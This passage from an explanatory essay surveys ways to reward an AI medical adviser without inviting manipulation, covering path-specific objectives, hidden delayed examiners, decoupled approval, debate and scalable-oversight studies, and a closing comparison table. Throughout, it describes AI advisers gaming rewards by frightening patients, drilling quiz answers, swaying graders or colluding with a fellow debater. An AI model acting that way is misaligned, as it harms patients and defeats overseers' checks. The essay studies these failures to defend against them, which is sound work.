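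To do this, they calculate the reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would have done under some default action. If $Z$ is the delicate part, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar{a}$ the default, the objective is

$$U\big(a,\, Z_{\bar{a}}\big)$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the state $Z$ would have reached under the default. The action still has its real effect on everything else.

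Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The new objective calculates the reward as if the person were still standing on the path, so the short path earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. The agent will still respond to the delicate state by taking the short path if the person falls in by accident, but it doesn't use that state as a means to earn points.

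Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles, in which users come to like whatever topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling.

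The hospital can't treat the patient's whole state of mind as delicate, because the calculation would then use the knowledge she would have had if the adviser had said nothing, and every lesson would earn the same reward as silence. The hospital would have to divide her state of mind, counting the adviser's effect on her knowledge while holding her fear, trust and values at their default levels. The frightening lesson would then lose its advantage, because the calculation would leave out her fear.

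To calculate that reward, however, the hospital would need to know how much a frightened patient would have learned from the same words if she hadn't been frightened. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify quantities like this, except for effects over a single step, so designers need extra assumptions or a simulation, in this case of the patient's mind. Even an adviser with no incentive to frighten her might do so as a side effect of describing the risks, and a person facing an operation may be less stable than a puzzle box.

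### Separate the teacher from the examiner

If the hospital keeps its quiz, it can at least hide the questions from the adviser. A separate examiner would write new questions after the conversation, choosing them at random from the whole topic, and ask them some weeks later, on a date that neither the patient nor the adviser knew. The adviser then couldn't supply the answers or drill the patient on them, because it wouldn't know what the questions were.

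The delay before a quiz changes which lessons earn the most reward. In an invented example, a patient who memorises a list answers 80 per cent of questions correctly the same day and 20 per cent a month later. A patient who works through the reasons scores 60 per cent the same day and 45 per cent a month later. Teaching the list therefore earns the AI more reward if the quiz is given the same day, but less if it is given a month later.

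Late tests are expensive, but the hospital needn't test everyone. If it tests one patient in ten at random and counts each result ten times, each kind of lesson earns the same average reward as it would if everyone were tested, although training becomes noisier. The adviser should have no contact with the patient between the lesson and the test, because it would have an incentive to get her to study for it.

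Separation can also protect a human grader from the adviser's influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval, in which the feedback is about a different action from the one the AI took. A grader could grade a second reply that the adviser had drafted but not sent, so the adviser isn't rewarded for the reply that might have swayed the grader. This method can't protect the patient, because she has to learn from the reply she receives.

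A hidden test still measures only what the patient knows at the end. If fear helps her remember, she will do well on the test after the frightening lesson, perhaps better after a month than on the day. The experiments with maths tutors suggest a similar limitation, since the student's test results barely distinguished teaching from handing over the solution.

### Let two AIs argue in front of her

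A second AI could check the adviser, just as an examiner checks the patient. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano imagines a user who needs advice from experts who care about neither her nor the truth. She has little time, doesn't know the field and controls only the experts' incentives. She could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive.

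In the hospital example, the second AI would be rewarded for talking the patient out of the first AI's advice. If the first AI had not mentioned lasting pain, the second would gain by mentioning it. Debate therefore works against omissions and one-sided lessons, which a truthfulness rule allows and a quiz may miss.

But both AIs earn their reward by persuading her, whatever the facts are, so the better-supported side will tend to win only if it is easier to defend to her. Christiano wanted to test this on people, with a few experts, a judge from outside the field and a hard question, in sessions of two to eight hours. The same experts would face many judges so that they had time to discover which tricks worked. He warned that the results might look too good, because human experts may follow the norms of polite discussion or be bad at deception.

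Researchers have since run similar tests with AI debaters, mostly to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate better than advice from a single AI "consultant", but that consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time, which made it easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* tested simple forms of assistance, and none raised overall accuracy above what people achieved by consulting a capable model freely. The team knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten free consultation. However, the paper tested only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers.

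Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already held strong views. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after a debate and fell by 1.3 per cent after they consulted one AI.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bears more directly on understanding because it also tested people on related subtopics. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent on the topics they had heard debated, a statistically significant gain. On the related subtopics they went from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which the paper describes as transfer. But the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so it is no real evidence that the judges learned anything they could use elsewhere. A patient might likewise leave a debate with the right answer about surgery but no better idea of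 how to think about her next decision.

Replacing the human judge with a model gave mixed results in the same study. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to the hospital's problem because it uses debate to assign rewards rather than to help a person find an answer. It also summarises *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. The 2025 paper cautions that its simple form of debate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If both of the hospital's AIs also gained from making patients feel confident, they might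 not challenge each other's comforting simplifications.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes an "agent score difference" that could help to check any of the rewards above. It measures how far a mechanism favours telling the truth over deception. The hospital could instruct one copy of its adviser to teach honestly and another to raise the score by any means, then compare their scores before training anything. If the second copy found the frightening lesson, the honest one would score lower and the reward would fail the check. The check can find only the tricks that the second copy thinks of, and long training may turn up others.

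The table sets each proposal against the main problem it leaves.

| Proposal | What it blocks | Main problem left | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban extreme practices | Known tricks that a judge can spot | The AI switches to similar methods | Partial success with tutors and simulated users |
| List permitted forms of explanation | Tricks nobody has thought of | Selection, order and drilling | No direct test |
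| Give the AI values close to people's | Steering for the AI's own ends | Bad means to shared ends | No direct test |
| Choose facts by value of information | Drilling and useless facts | No check that she understood, and some true facts mislead her | Worked examples only |
| Penalise changes in values | Changing what she wants | Good lessons also change values | None, and its author has discarded the formula |
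| Indifference to her conclusion | Pushing her towards one choice | Full indifference gives no reason to explain well | No direct test |
| Path-specific objective | Using her fear or trust as a means | Her knowledge and fear are hard to separate, and side effects remain | Toy example and a recommender simulation |
| Separate examiner, hidden and delayed tests | Supplied answers and cramming | Bad means that really do improve memory | Partial tests with simulated students |
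| Debate | Omissions and one-sided advice | Rewards persuasion, with no clear evidence of transfer | Mixed results with human judges |
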